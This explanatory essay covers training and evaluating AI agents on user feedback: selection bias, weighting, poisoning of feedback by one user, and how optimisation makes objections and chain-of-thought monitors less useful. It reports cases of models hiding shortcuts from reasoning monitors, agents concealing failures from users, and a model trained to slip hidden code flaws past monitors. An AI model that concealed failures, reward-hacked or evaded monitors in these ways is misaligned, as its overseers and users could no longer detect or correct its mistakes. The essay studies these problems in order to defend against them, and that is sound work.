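Training on the feedback gave mixed results. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained smaller models on the rewrites. Compared with training on answers written without the complaint, this usually raised scores on a test with short questions but always lowered them on a test with longer, more detailed requests.

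Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the model judging the answers is partly at fault. They planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve them. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. Yet when the larger model fixed an error with feedback but not without it, the judge preferred the corrected answer only 55% of the time.

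Real conversations showed the same pattern, but that evidence is weaker. A model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and its agreement with a human annotator was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 for the planted errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 47.9% of real complaints applied to everyone who asks the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Her complaint is useful for her next recipe. Training a shared model on many such complaints would move everyone's recipes toward the tastes of people who often correct the chatbot.

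### How much one user can change

A single user can also skew the data on purpose. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker had an ordinary account and could only write prompts and rate the replies. A public dataset stood in for other users' feedback. In the standard setup, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

In a multiple-choice test about an invented animal, the attack raised the share of false answers from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, 100 examples from the attacker among 10,000 ordinary ones raised false answers from 34% to 73%. Success depended mainly on the number of bad examples, not their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker's examples all push in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does not counteract them. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a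 company that relied on such tests would miss the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples came from the attacker, only 16% of answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception and appeared in 60% of the programs after the standard attack. The attack was also less effective with a training method that compares pairs of replies. The researchers did not test commercial systems, which may filter ratings before training on them.

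An honest enthusiast with strong, consistent tastes might shift a model in a similar way. That is conjecture, because the experiments included only deliberate attacks.

### Giving each user one vote

The simplest correction is to divide the weight of each signal by the number of signals its user left. In the coding example, each signal from a heavy user then counts for one sixtieth, and support for the change falls from 60% to the correct 32%. The same rule should limit the influence of an attacker with one account, but not of an attacker who opens two hundred.

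One drawback of equal weights is that a light user's only signal, which may be accidental, counts as much as sixty reactions from someone who knows the product well. More importantly, the rule can only rebalance people who left at least one signal.

### Inverse-probability weighting

A more general method gives extra weight to people who resemble those who rarely react. Let pᵢ be the probability that user i leaves a signal. Let Rᵢ be 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't, and let Yᵢ be 1 if she is satisfied and 0 otherwise. For N users, the estimated share who are satisfied is

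(1/N) × Σ RᵢYᵢ/pᵢ.

Rᵢ equals pᵢ on average, so Rᵢ/pᵢ averages 1 and each person counts once. The following example applies this to an invented product with 200 enthusiasts and 800 other users.

| | Enthusiasts | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| Chance of reacting | 50% | 5% | |
| Signals | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Positive signals | 80 | 24 | 104 (74%) |
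| Positive signals, weighted | 160 | 480 | 640 (64%) |

The weighting recovers the true 64%, but 24 people now determine three quarters of the result. One more happy reaction among the others would raise the estimate by 2 percentage points. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists this high variance and the dependence on accurate probabilities as weaknesses of the method. Capping the weights reduces the variance but moves the estimate back toward the people who react most.

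Accurate probabilities are hardest to get when users' satisfaction affects whether they react. Suppose 1,000 conversations about one topic produce 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Both rows below fit these counts exactly.

| Satisfied users | Chance that a satisfied user reacts | Chance that a dissatisfied user reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (40%) | 5% | 5% |
| 800 (80%) | 2.5% | 15% |

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes this as two equations with three unknowns. A company can calculate the topic's reaction rate (5% here), but weighting by that rate assumes that the first row holds.

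Researchers tested several corrections on about 10,000 responses that GPT-4 had scored, 62.5% of them as good. They simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to react to a bad response as to a good one. The raw feedback implied that only 26% of the responses were good, and inverse-probability weighting by topic raised this estimate only to 38%. When satisfaction did not affect whether users reacted, the weighted estimate was almost exact.

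A model with rough assumptions about how people react did better, estimating 55% with a range of 38% to 72%. It assumed that about 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to react. These assumptions happened to be close to the rates in the simulation, where the typical ratio was about 3. When satisfied and dissatisfied users in the simulation reacted at the same rate, the model's estimate was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw feedback. A company that makes wrong assumptions about how its users react can therefore get a worse estimate than the raw feedback would give.

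### What silence means

Thumbs at least come in two kinds. Many implicit signals, such as copying a reply, have no negative version, and it is tempting to treat every uncopied reply as a failure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, instead separate whether the user liked the reply from whether she was disposed to act. If she likes it with probability y and is disposed to act with probability t, the probability that she liked a reply she did not copy is

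y(1 − t)/(1 − yt).

If y is 0.7 and t is 0.6, as it might be for a factual answer that people often paste into a document, users liked 48% of the replies they didn't copy. In casual conversation, where t might be 0.05, they liked 69% of them. An uncopied factual answer is therefore a stronger sign of failure than an uncopied chat reply, but neither is close to proof.

The researchers trained reward models on three public datasets with simulated copying. Plain inverse-probability weighting explained less of the variation in true preferences than treating silence as dislike did on one dataset, and only slightly more on the other two. Their own method did much better on all three. But they can directly observe only the product yt, so a reply that few people like and many would copy can look the same as one that many like and few would copy. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that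 the model has already estimated these probabilities correctly.

### Groups that leave no signals

If a group never reacts, p is zero and the weight 1/p is undefined. A better formula can't solve this, because the reactions contain no information about that group. Suppose 20% of users never react and 64% of the others are satisfied. Overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 51%, if none of the silent users are satisfied, to 71%, if all of them are. Spreading the missing weight over the other users gives 64%, but this assumes that silent users are satisfied at the same rate.

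The company needs another way to learn about these users. It can pick sessions at random, whether or not the user reacted, and have people judge them. With 400 sessions, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using a small set of human judgments to check how much bias remains after a correction. But a judge who reads a transcript may not know whether the program worked the next day. The company could ask the users, who do know, but a survey would again miss people who don't respond.

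Some signals cover people who never click. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read replies and used webcams to track where they looked. Adding these data to a model that used only the text raised its accuracy in predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. However, the workers' habits differed widely, and people who let a company track their gaze are hardly typical users either.

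### Separate models for separate groups

Where groups want different things, a company could give each group its own version instead of looking for the right average. In the coding example, if only heavy users get the change, 70% of people get the version they prefer, compared with 32% if everyone gets it and 68% if nobody does. The gain over 68% is small because there are few heavy users. Counted in signals, separate versions also satisfy 70%, compared with 60% if everyone gets the change and 40% if nobody does. Separate versions do best either way, so the company no longer has to decide whether to count people or signals.

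This remedy requires enough data from each group, so it can't help a group that leaves no signals. The company must also guess which group a new user belongs to. Detailed grouping can also help a model target users who reward harmful replies, as the simulated therapy chatbot learned to do with 2% of its users. Letting users choose a setting, such as how eagerly Copilot makes suggestions, avoids the guesswork, but many people never open the settings.

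### When dissatisfied users leave

An agent can appear to improve when users leave, even if it hasn't changed. For example, an agent might have 500 expert users and 500 beginners. It satisfies 80% of the experts and 40% of the beginners, and each month 10% of the experts and 30% of the beginners leave.

| | At the start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 500 | 266 |
| Beginners | 500 | 59 |
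| Satisfied, among those who remain | 60% | 73% |

Satisfaction has risen by 13 points because two thirds of the users have left. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain.

Training on the remaining users' signals could then make the bias reinforce itself. Suppose a change to the agent has a value of +1 for each expert and −2 for each beginner. At the start, its average value is −0.5, so training would not lead to the change. After six months, experts are 82% of the users and the average is about +0.5, so training would lead to it. More beginners would then leave, and those who stayed would have even less influence on the next update.

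There is some evidence for the first step. Han and colleagues found that new users whose share of thumbs-down on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of continuing to use the chatbot. Like their result for hearts, this is only a correlation. The rest of the loop is conjecture. Most of the experiments that Wang, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft knew of did not significantly affect how often people visited, which suggests that single changes rarely start the loop. However, a short test could miss a small effect that adds up over many updates.

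New users also weaken the loop, because they provide fresh signals before they decide whether to stay. A company may reasonably specialize in experts if it does so knowingly and beginners have a better alternative.

An A/B test can detect departures if the company counts everyone it assigned to each version. Suppose it assigns 1,000 people to each. With version A, 900 keep using the agent and 60% of them (540 people) are satisfied. With version B, 700 keep using it and 70% of them (490 people) are satisfied. B has the higher satisfaction rate among people who stayed, even though it leaves fewer people satisfied overall. Some people left because they had finished their project, but random assignment should make their number about equal in both groups, so they do not explain why B lost 200 more people than A.

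## Keeping a signal useful for finding failures after it has been optimized

Weighting can correct for differences in who reacts, but not for reactions that no longer indicate failures. A company reads complaints and undone edits partly to learn where its agent fails. If it also trains the agent to avoid provoking them, they become rarer, and those that remain may be much less useful for finding failures.

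### Fewer objections, more hidden failures

Suppose a company's agent fails in 20% of sessions. Users object, by complaining or undoing its work, in 60% of the failures. They also object in 10% of the successes, perhaps because they changed their minds. The company then trains the agent to avoid objections. Afterwards, the agent fails in 15% of sessions, and users object in 15% of the failures and 8% of the successes.

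| Per 10,000 sessions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Failures with an objection | 1,200 | 225 |
| Silent failures | 800 | 1,275 |
| Successes with an objection | 800 | 680 |
| All objections | 2,000 | 905 |
| Failures, as a share of objections | 60% | 25% |

The training cut the agent's failure rate by a quarter, from 20% to 15% of sessions. Objections fell by more than half, from 20% to 9% of sessions, which makes the improvement look much larger than it is. Silent failures rose from 8% to 12.75% of sessions. An engineer who reads 100 sessions with objections now finds 25 failures instead of 60. A quiet session is also weaker evidence of success than it was. Quiet sessions used to fail half as often as the average session (10% compared with 20%), and now they fail almost as often (14% compared with 15%).

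Part of the drop from 60% to 25% is harmless, because any alarm is wrong more often when there is less to find. Writing the calculation in odds separates the two causes. The odds that an objection indicates a failure are the overall odds of failure times the ratio of the two objection rates:

before: (20/80) × (60/10) = 1.5, or 60%

after: (15/85) × (15/8) = 0.33, or 25%

If the ratio had stayed at 6, the lower failure rate would have reduced the 60% only to 51%, so the rest of the drop is a Goodhart effect.

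The company sees only the objection rate. If it assumes that users react as they did before, it will expect a failure rate of f to produce objections in 0.1 + 0.5f of sessions, and so estimate f as (objection rate − 0.1)/0.5. An objection rate of 9.05% gives an estimate of −1.9%, and because a failure rate can't be negative, someone would notice the problem. If objections had fallen only to 12%, the estimate would have been a believable 4%, and the team would probably have taken it as good news.

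### Google's accidental penalty

The best recent measurement of training making a diagnostic signal less useful comes from models' written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

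Cheng (2026) quotes more of Google's account in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% drop was in the frequency of terms related to hacking, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted the telltale words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter. The reasoning still revealed 64% of the shortcuts, so it remained worth reading to find them, but it was useless for measuring the trend.

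Google also had a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. One pair of small runs could still differ by chance. However, an earlier OpenAI experiment had a similar result, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on training with monitors that read a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning.

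### How far the comparison with users holds

Training against telltale words in a model's reasoning and training against user complaints both penalize a sign of failure, and the sign can disappear while the failure remains. The model writes its own reasoning, so training can remove the telltale words directly. But to avoid a complaint without fixing the failure, the agent has to change what the user notices, for example through its final report. That is harder when the user can see that a program crashes.

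The incentives also differ. The essay summarizes a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues that classifies a reward for the reasoning as aligned with the reward for the final output, unrelated to it, or in conflict with it. In their experiments, only conflicting rewards made the reasoning less informative. Google's penalty probably conflicted with the output reward, because a successful shortcut can raise the output score, but mentioning it in the reasoning is penalized.

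For user objections, the conflict depends on the task. An agent that can do the job can avoid objections by doing it well, but one that can't can avoid them only by hiding the failure, as the booking assistant did. Training will therefore probably make objections less useful for finding failures, especially on the hardest tasks, where the company most needs them.

Google could also look for shortcuts in the solutions and compare them with what the model had written. A company that relies on objections often has no such independent record of failures, so it has to create one.

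### Signals kept out of training

The most direct safeguard is to keep a signal out of both training and release decisions. The essay argues that proxies are much more useful for evaluation if developers have not trained on them, because a model trained on a proxy will look good by that proxy whether or not its behavior is good. It adds that a signal developers have not trained on can also fail if its errors resemble those of a signal in the reward.

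Suppose the company trains the agent on users' objections and holds out repairs, which are cases where users rewrite the agent's code by hand within a week. Before training, users notice 70% of failures. They object to six sevenths of these and repair five sevenths, so objections catch 60% of all failures and repairs catch 50%. Then the agent learns to hide its failures, and users notice only 17.5%. At the same rates of objection and repair, objections now catch 15% and repairs catch 12.5%. Repairs have lost three quarters of their sensitivity even though the company never trained on them, because users have to notice a failure before they can object to it or repair it.

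A log entry showing that the agent never ran the tests would have remained useful, because it doesn't depend on what the user notices. Companies should choose held-out signals that can detect failures in a different way from the optimized signal. To check whether signals share weaknesses, they could train a small copy of the agent on one signal and measure how much worse the others become at detecting the remaining failures.

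Holding out users instead of a signal won't reveal failures that the agent has learned to hide. If a company trains on the objections of half its users and tests on those of the other half, it protects against fitting the quirks of particular sessions, but the agent will hide its failures from both halves.

Holding out a signal means giving up the training it could have provided. It also requires discipline, because the people who build the agent will want to see its score on that signal.

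### What each release decision uses up

Choosing releases by a held-out signal also optimizes it, and the pressure depends on how many candidates the company compares. Rank every version the team might have produced by its held-out score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random version's rank, u, is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n independent versions has a rank with probability density nu^(n−1), because the other n − 1 versions must all rank lower. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

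log n + (n − 1) × E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n for the winner. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

Researchers had often treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it gives only an upper limit on the divergence. For example, if versions come in only two equally common kinds, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many versions the company compares.

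| Candidates compared | Most selection possible (nats) | Chance that at least one has a flaw found in 1% of versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 10% |
| 30 | 2.43 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63% |

If the flaw always produces the best score, as a bug that counted automatic saves as acceptances might, the last column also shows the chance that the flaw reaches users. Picking the best-scoring of ten candidates can make a rare flaw up to ten times as likely in a company's product. Training can increase the risk much more, because it can turn a rare behavior into the usual one.

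Selection noise also makes the winner's measured failure rate too low. If ten candidates all fail in 15% of sessions and people judge 400 sessions from each, the candidate with the lowest measured rate will appear to fail in about 12.3%. Judging a fresh sample of the winner's sessions corrects this, but it doesn't reveal failures that the judges missed both times.

Optimization pressure adds up over successive releases. If each of ten rounds starts from the previous winner and picks the best of ten candidates, the total can reach 14 nats. A single round would need more than three million candidates to reach the same total.

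A company can slow this down by using the signal only to reject bad versions. If 90% of versions pass a test, requiring a pass applies log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, of optimization, compared with up to 1.4 nats for picking the best of ten. But this adds up over frequent tests. If 95% of versions passed and the company released one every five hours, as Cursor could with Composer, the total would reach about 1.7 nats in a week.

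An example in the essay shows why rejecting bad versions is still safer than training on the same test. Suppose that nine in ten training methods produce a misaligned model, one that pursues something other than what its developers want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every model that fails and try another method at random, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train models to pass and the test is easy to fake, the chance stays at about 10%.

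Real teams fall somewhere in between. They study why a version failed and choose the next attempt partly because it seems likely to pass, so they learn to pass the test as well as improve the product.

### Reading sessions that nobody complained about

Judging randomly chosen sessions can show how satisfied silent users are, and it can also uncover failures that users didn't complain about. The company in the first example would have found 225 of its agent's 1,500 failures if it had read only complaints.

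The number of sessions the company needs to review depends on the change it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate among quiet sessions from 10% to 14%, it needs about 1,000 quiet sessions from each version. At ten minutes per session, that is about 170 hours of work per version, which is feasible for a quarterly release but not for one every five hours.

A company that can't afford to measure the failure rate of every version can at least check whether users still object when the agent fails, which is much cheaper. In 100 random sessions from the old version, a judge would find about 20 failures, 12 of them with objections. In 100 from the new version, she would find about 15 failures, only two of them with objections. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

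The labeled failures have to come from the version the company is checking. Failures from an older version only show how users react to that version's mistakes, and the new version may make mistakes that are harder to notice. The judges also shouldn't know whether the user objected, or they will tend to find failures when the user did.

Audits fail when the judges miss the same failures that users missed. Suppose 14% of quiet sessions are failures, and judges recognize 60% of them but wrongly flag 5% of the successes. The judges will report a failure rate of about 12.7%. If the agent then becomes better at hiding its mistakes and judges recognize only 40%, they will report 9.9%, and the agent will seem to have improved even though the true rate is still 14%. The company can test its judges by mixing in sessions that it already knows failed, for example because a bug surfaced later. Customers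 may also refuse to let anyone read their sessions, so the sample covers only those who agree.

An automatic judge costs less, but it needs the same checks. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that when developers keep updating a model and its evaluator together, the two can end up with the same blind spots. A failure detector that a company retrains every week on user complaints will be worst at finding the failures that users don't complain about.

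OpenAI has developed this kind of recheck for written reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues introduce tests for whether a monitor can still recognize misbehavior from a model's reasoning, because new training methods or larger models might change that. Their metric, g-mean², is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags times the share of good cases it doesn't flag. Applied to the first example, it falls from 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to 0.15 × 0.92 = 0.14. Objections made at random at the new rate would score 0.08. The metric doesn't depend on how common failures are, so a company can compare versions that fail at different rates.

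*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) announced that OpenAI was releasing most of the datasets and the code for the metric. Other developers can now run the same checks. But public test cases can end up in training data, so a company that uses them still needs private ones.

### Keeping some users on an older model

Objections can also become rarer because users get tired of complaining or learn which requests to avoid. To separate this from changes in the agent, a company can keep a small, randomly chosen share of users on an older model.

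Suppose that over six months, objections fall from 20% to 9% of sessions in the main group and from 20% to 16% in the group with the old model. Changes in the users or their tasks probably account for four points of the 11-point drop, and the new model for the other seven. The comparison also catches slow drift over many small updates.

The people in this group get a worse agent for months, and the company has to keep the old model working with new tools. If the old version turns out to be dangerous, the company has to withdraw it and loses the comparison. The groups can also influence each other when colleagues with different versions work on the same code.

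This safeguard alone can't show whether fewer objections mean fewer failures, because an agent that hides its mistakes will also draw far fewer objections than the old model. The company still has to check a random sample from both groups for failures.

### Waiting for the outcome

Many silent failures eventually surface, such as when a traveler arrives at a hotel that has no room or a program breaks when the clocks change. Delayed outcomes, such as bugs found within a month, are therefore harder for an agent to influence than a user's first reaction.

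The main drawback of delayed outcomes is the wait. A company that releases a version every five hours will have shipped 144 versions by the time it has 30 days of results for one of them. Delayed outcomes are also noisy, because people delete good code when plans change and may never trace a bug to the session that caused it. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to predict from a model's replies than quick reactions are.

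Companies that run online experiments often deal with the delay by using a surrogate, a quick measure that predicts the slow outcome. The usual calculation takes the relationship between the two from old data and applies it to the new version. Suppose that with the old version, users accepted the agent's work in 70% of sessions. A month later, the task was still solved in 90% of those sessions and in 40% of the others. Overall, 75% of tasks were solved. The new version's acceptance rate is 80%, so the company predicts

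0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

The prediction assumes that accepted work is as reliable as before. If the new version won some of its acceptances by overstating its success, perhaps only 80% of accepted tasks stay solved. The true result is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, a loss of three points instead of the gain of five the company expected.

Doctors once made this error when treating heart attack patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

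A company can test a surrogate on its past experiments by checking whether the versions that raised the quick measure also improved the slow outcome. It should measure the two on different users. Otherwise, a version that happened to get easy tasks will look good on both, and the surrogate will seem better than it is. Past experiments can't show what happens once the company starts to optimize the surrogate. Meta's correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts, for instance, came from ten versions that it had not trained directly on hearts. The company therefore needs to check the surrogate against new delayed results from time to time, even if they arrive too late to affect the release they describe.

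### Counting what the agent does

The easiest safeguard is to count the agent's own actions, such as edits, questions and tool errors. This needs no human judges, covers every session and gives results within hours. Cursor used these counts to notice that Composer was editing less and less.

A change in such a rate doesn't show whether the agent got better or worse. An agent that asks more questions may have become more careful or may be avoiding work, so someone has to read examples. Tracking too many rates also creates false alarms. If a company tracks 100 rates and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get one per version on average, or about five a day with a release every five hours. People can also count only what they have thought of. Meta's researchers had to read replies before they knew that goodbyes were worth counting.

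Comparing how often a tool fails with how often the agent admits a failure can reveal more than either count alone. If a booking tool still fails in 5% of sessions but the share of sessions in which the agent admits a failure drops from 4.8% to 1%, the agent is hiding failures, however users react. This check works only for failures that leave a trace in the logs, so it would miss a subtly wrong calculation.

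Once a rate has changed, the company also wants to know which part of the training changed it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) proposes Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. Such a method might have traced Composer's extra questions to the reward for edits. The researchers report that the method worked in tests on several training setups, but it is too new for anyone to know how well it works on a live product.

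### Is a signal wasted if nobody trains on it?

The case for training on a good signal is that every training method relies on some proxy, so forbidding the best ones leaves developers with worse ones. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* leans toward this view and recommends that developers train on some proxies, perhaps many, and save others for evaluation. In the invented example, training on objections benefited users by preventing 500 failures in every 10,000 sessions.

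Whether users are better off overall depends on how much worse a silent failure is than one they notice. Let a failure with an objection cost the user 1 and a silent failure cost k. Per 100 sessions, failures cost 12 + 8k before training and 2.25 + 12.75k afterwards. Training helps only if

12 + 8k > 2.25 + 12.75k, or k < 2.05.

A clumsy sentence in a draft email may do the user almost no harm if she never notices it. But an agent that wrongly reports that it has backed up a database could easily do a hundred times as much harm as one that reports that the backup failed.

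Experiments suggest that the quality of the signal matters a great deal. The essay describes one by the research group FAR, which used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity to help label the training data. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the model learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, or the KL penalty was strong, the model lied less than 25% of the time. Users in the invented example objected to only 60% of failures. The thresholds may not carry over from lie detectors to people, but the result is a reason for caution wherever users miss many failures.

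Combining signals may also help. The essay describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. The model learned to get past a monitor that read only the code and another that also read the model's reasoning. When the researchers trained it against both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed. But each signal a developer adds to training leaves one fewer for checking the result.

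Engineers can also use a held-out signal to improve an agent without adding it to the reward, by finding and removing the causes of failures. In the example, they would have to eliminate a quarter of all failures to match the benefit of training, and they would have 1,200 flagged cases per 10,000 sessions to learn from. That seems achievable if a few bugs cause many of the failures, but unlikely if every failure is different. The essay also suggests having a model describe a detected fault in general terms, then training the agent on the principle that the fault violated. This should encourage concealment less than penalizing the detected cases, though the essay presents it as an untested idea.

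Some of the best signals for finding failures would make poor rewards, so developers lose little by keeping them out of training. A thousand audited sessions are far too few for live training that uses billions of tokens per update, and an outcome that arrives a month late reflects the behavior of a model that has since been replaced.

Objections are the difficult case because they are common and informative. A company that trains on them can start with a small weight and have people judge 100 random sessions from each major version. If the ratio of objections in failed sessions to objections in successful ones falls from 6 toward 2, the agent is probably learning to avoid objections faster than mistakes, and the company should reduce the weight.
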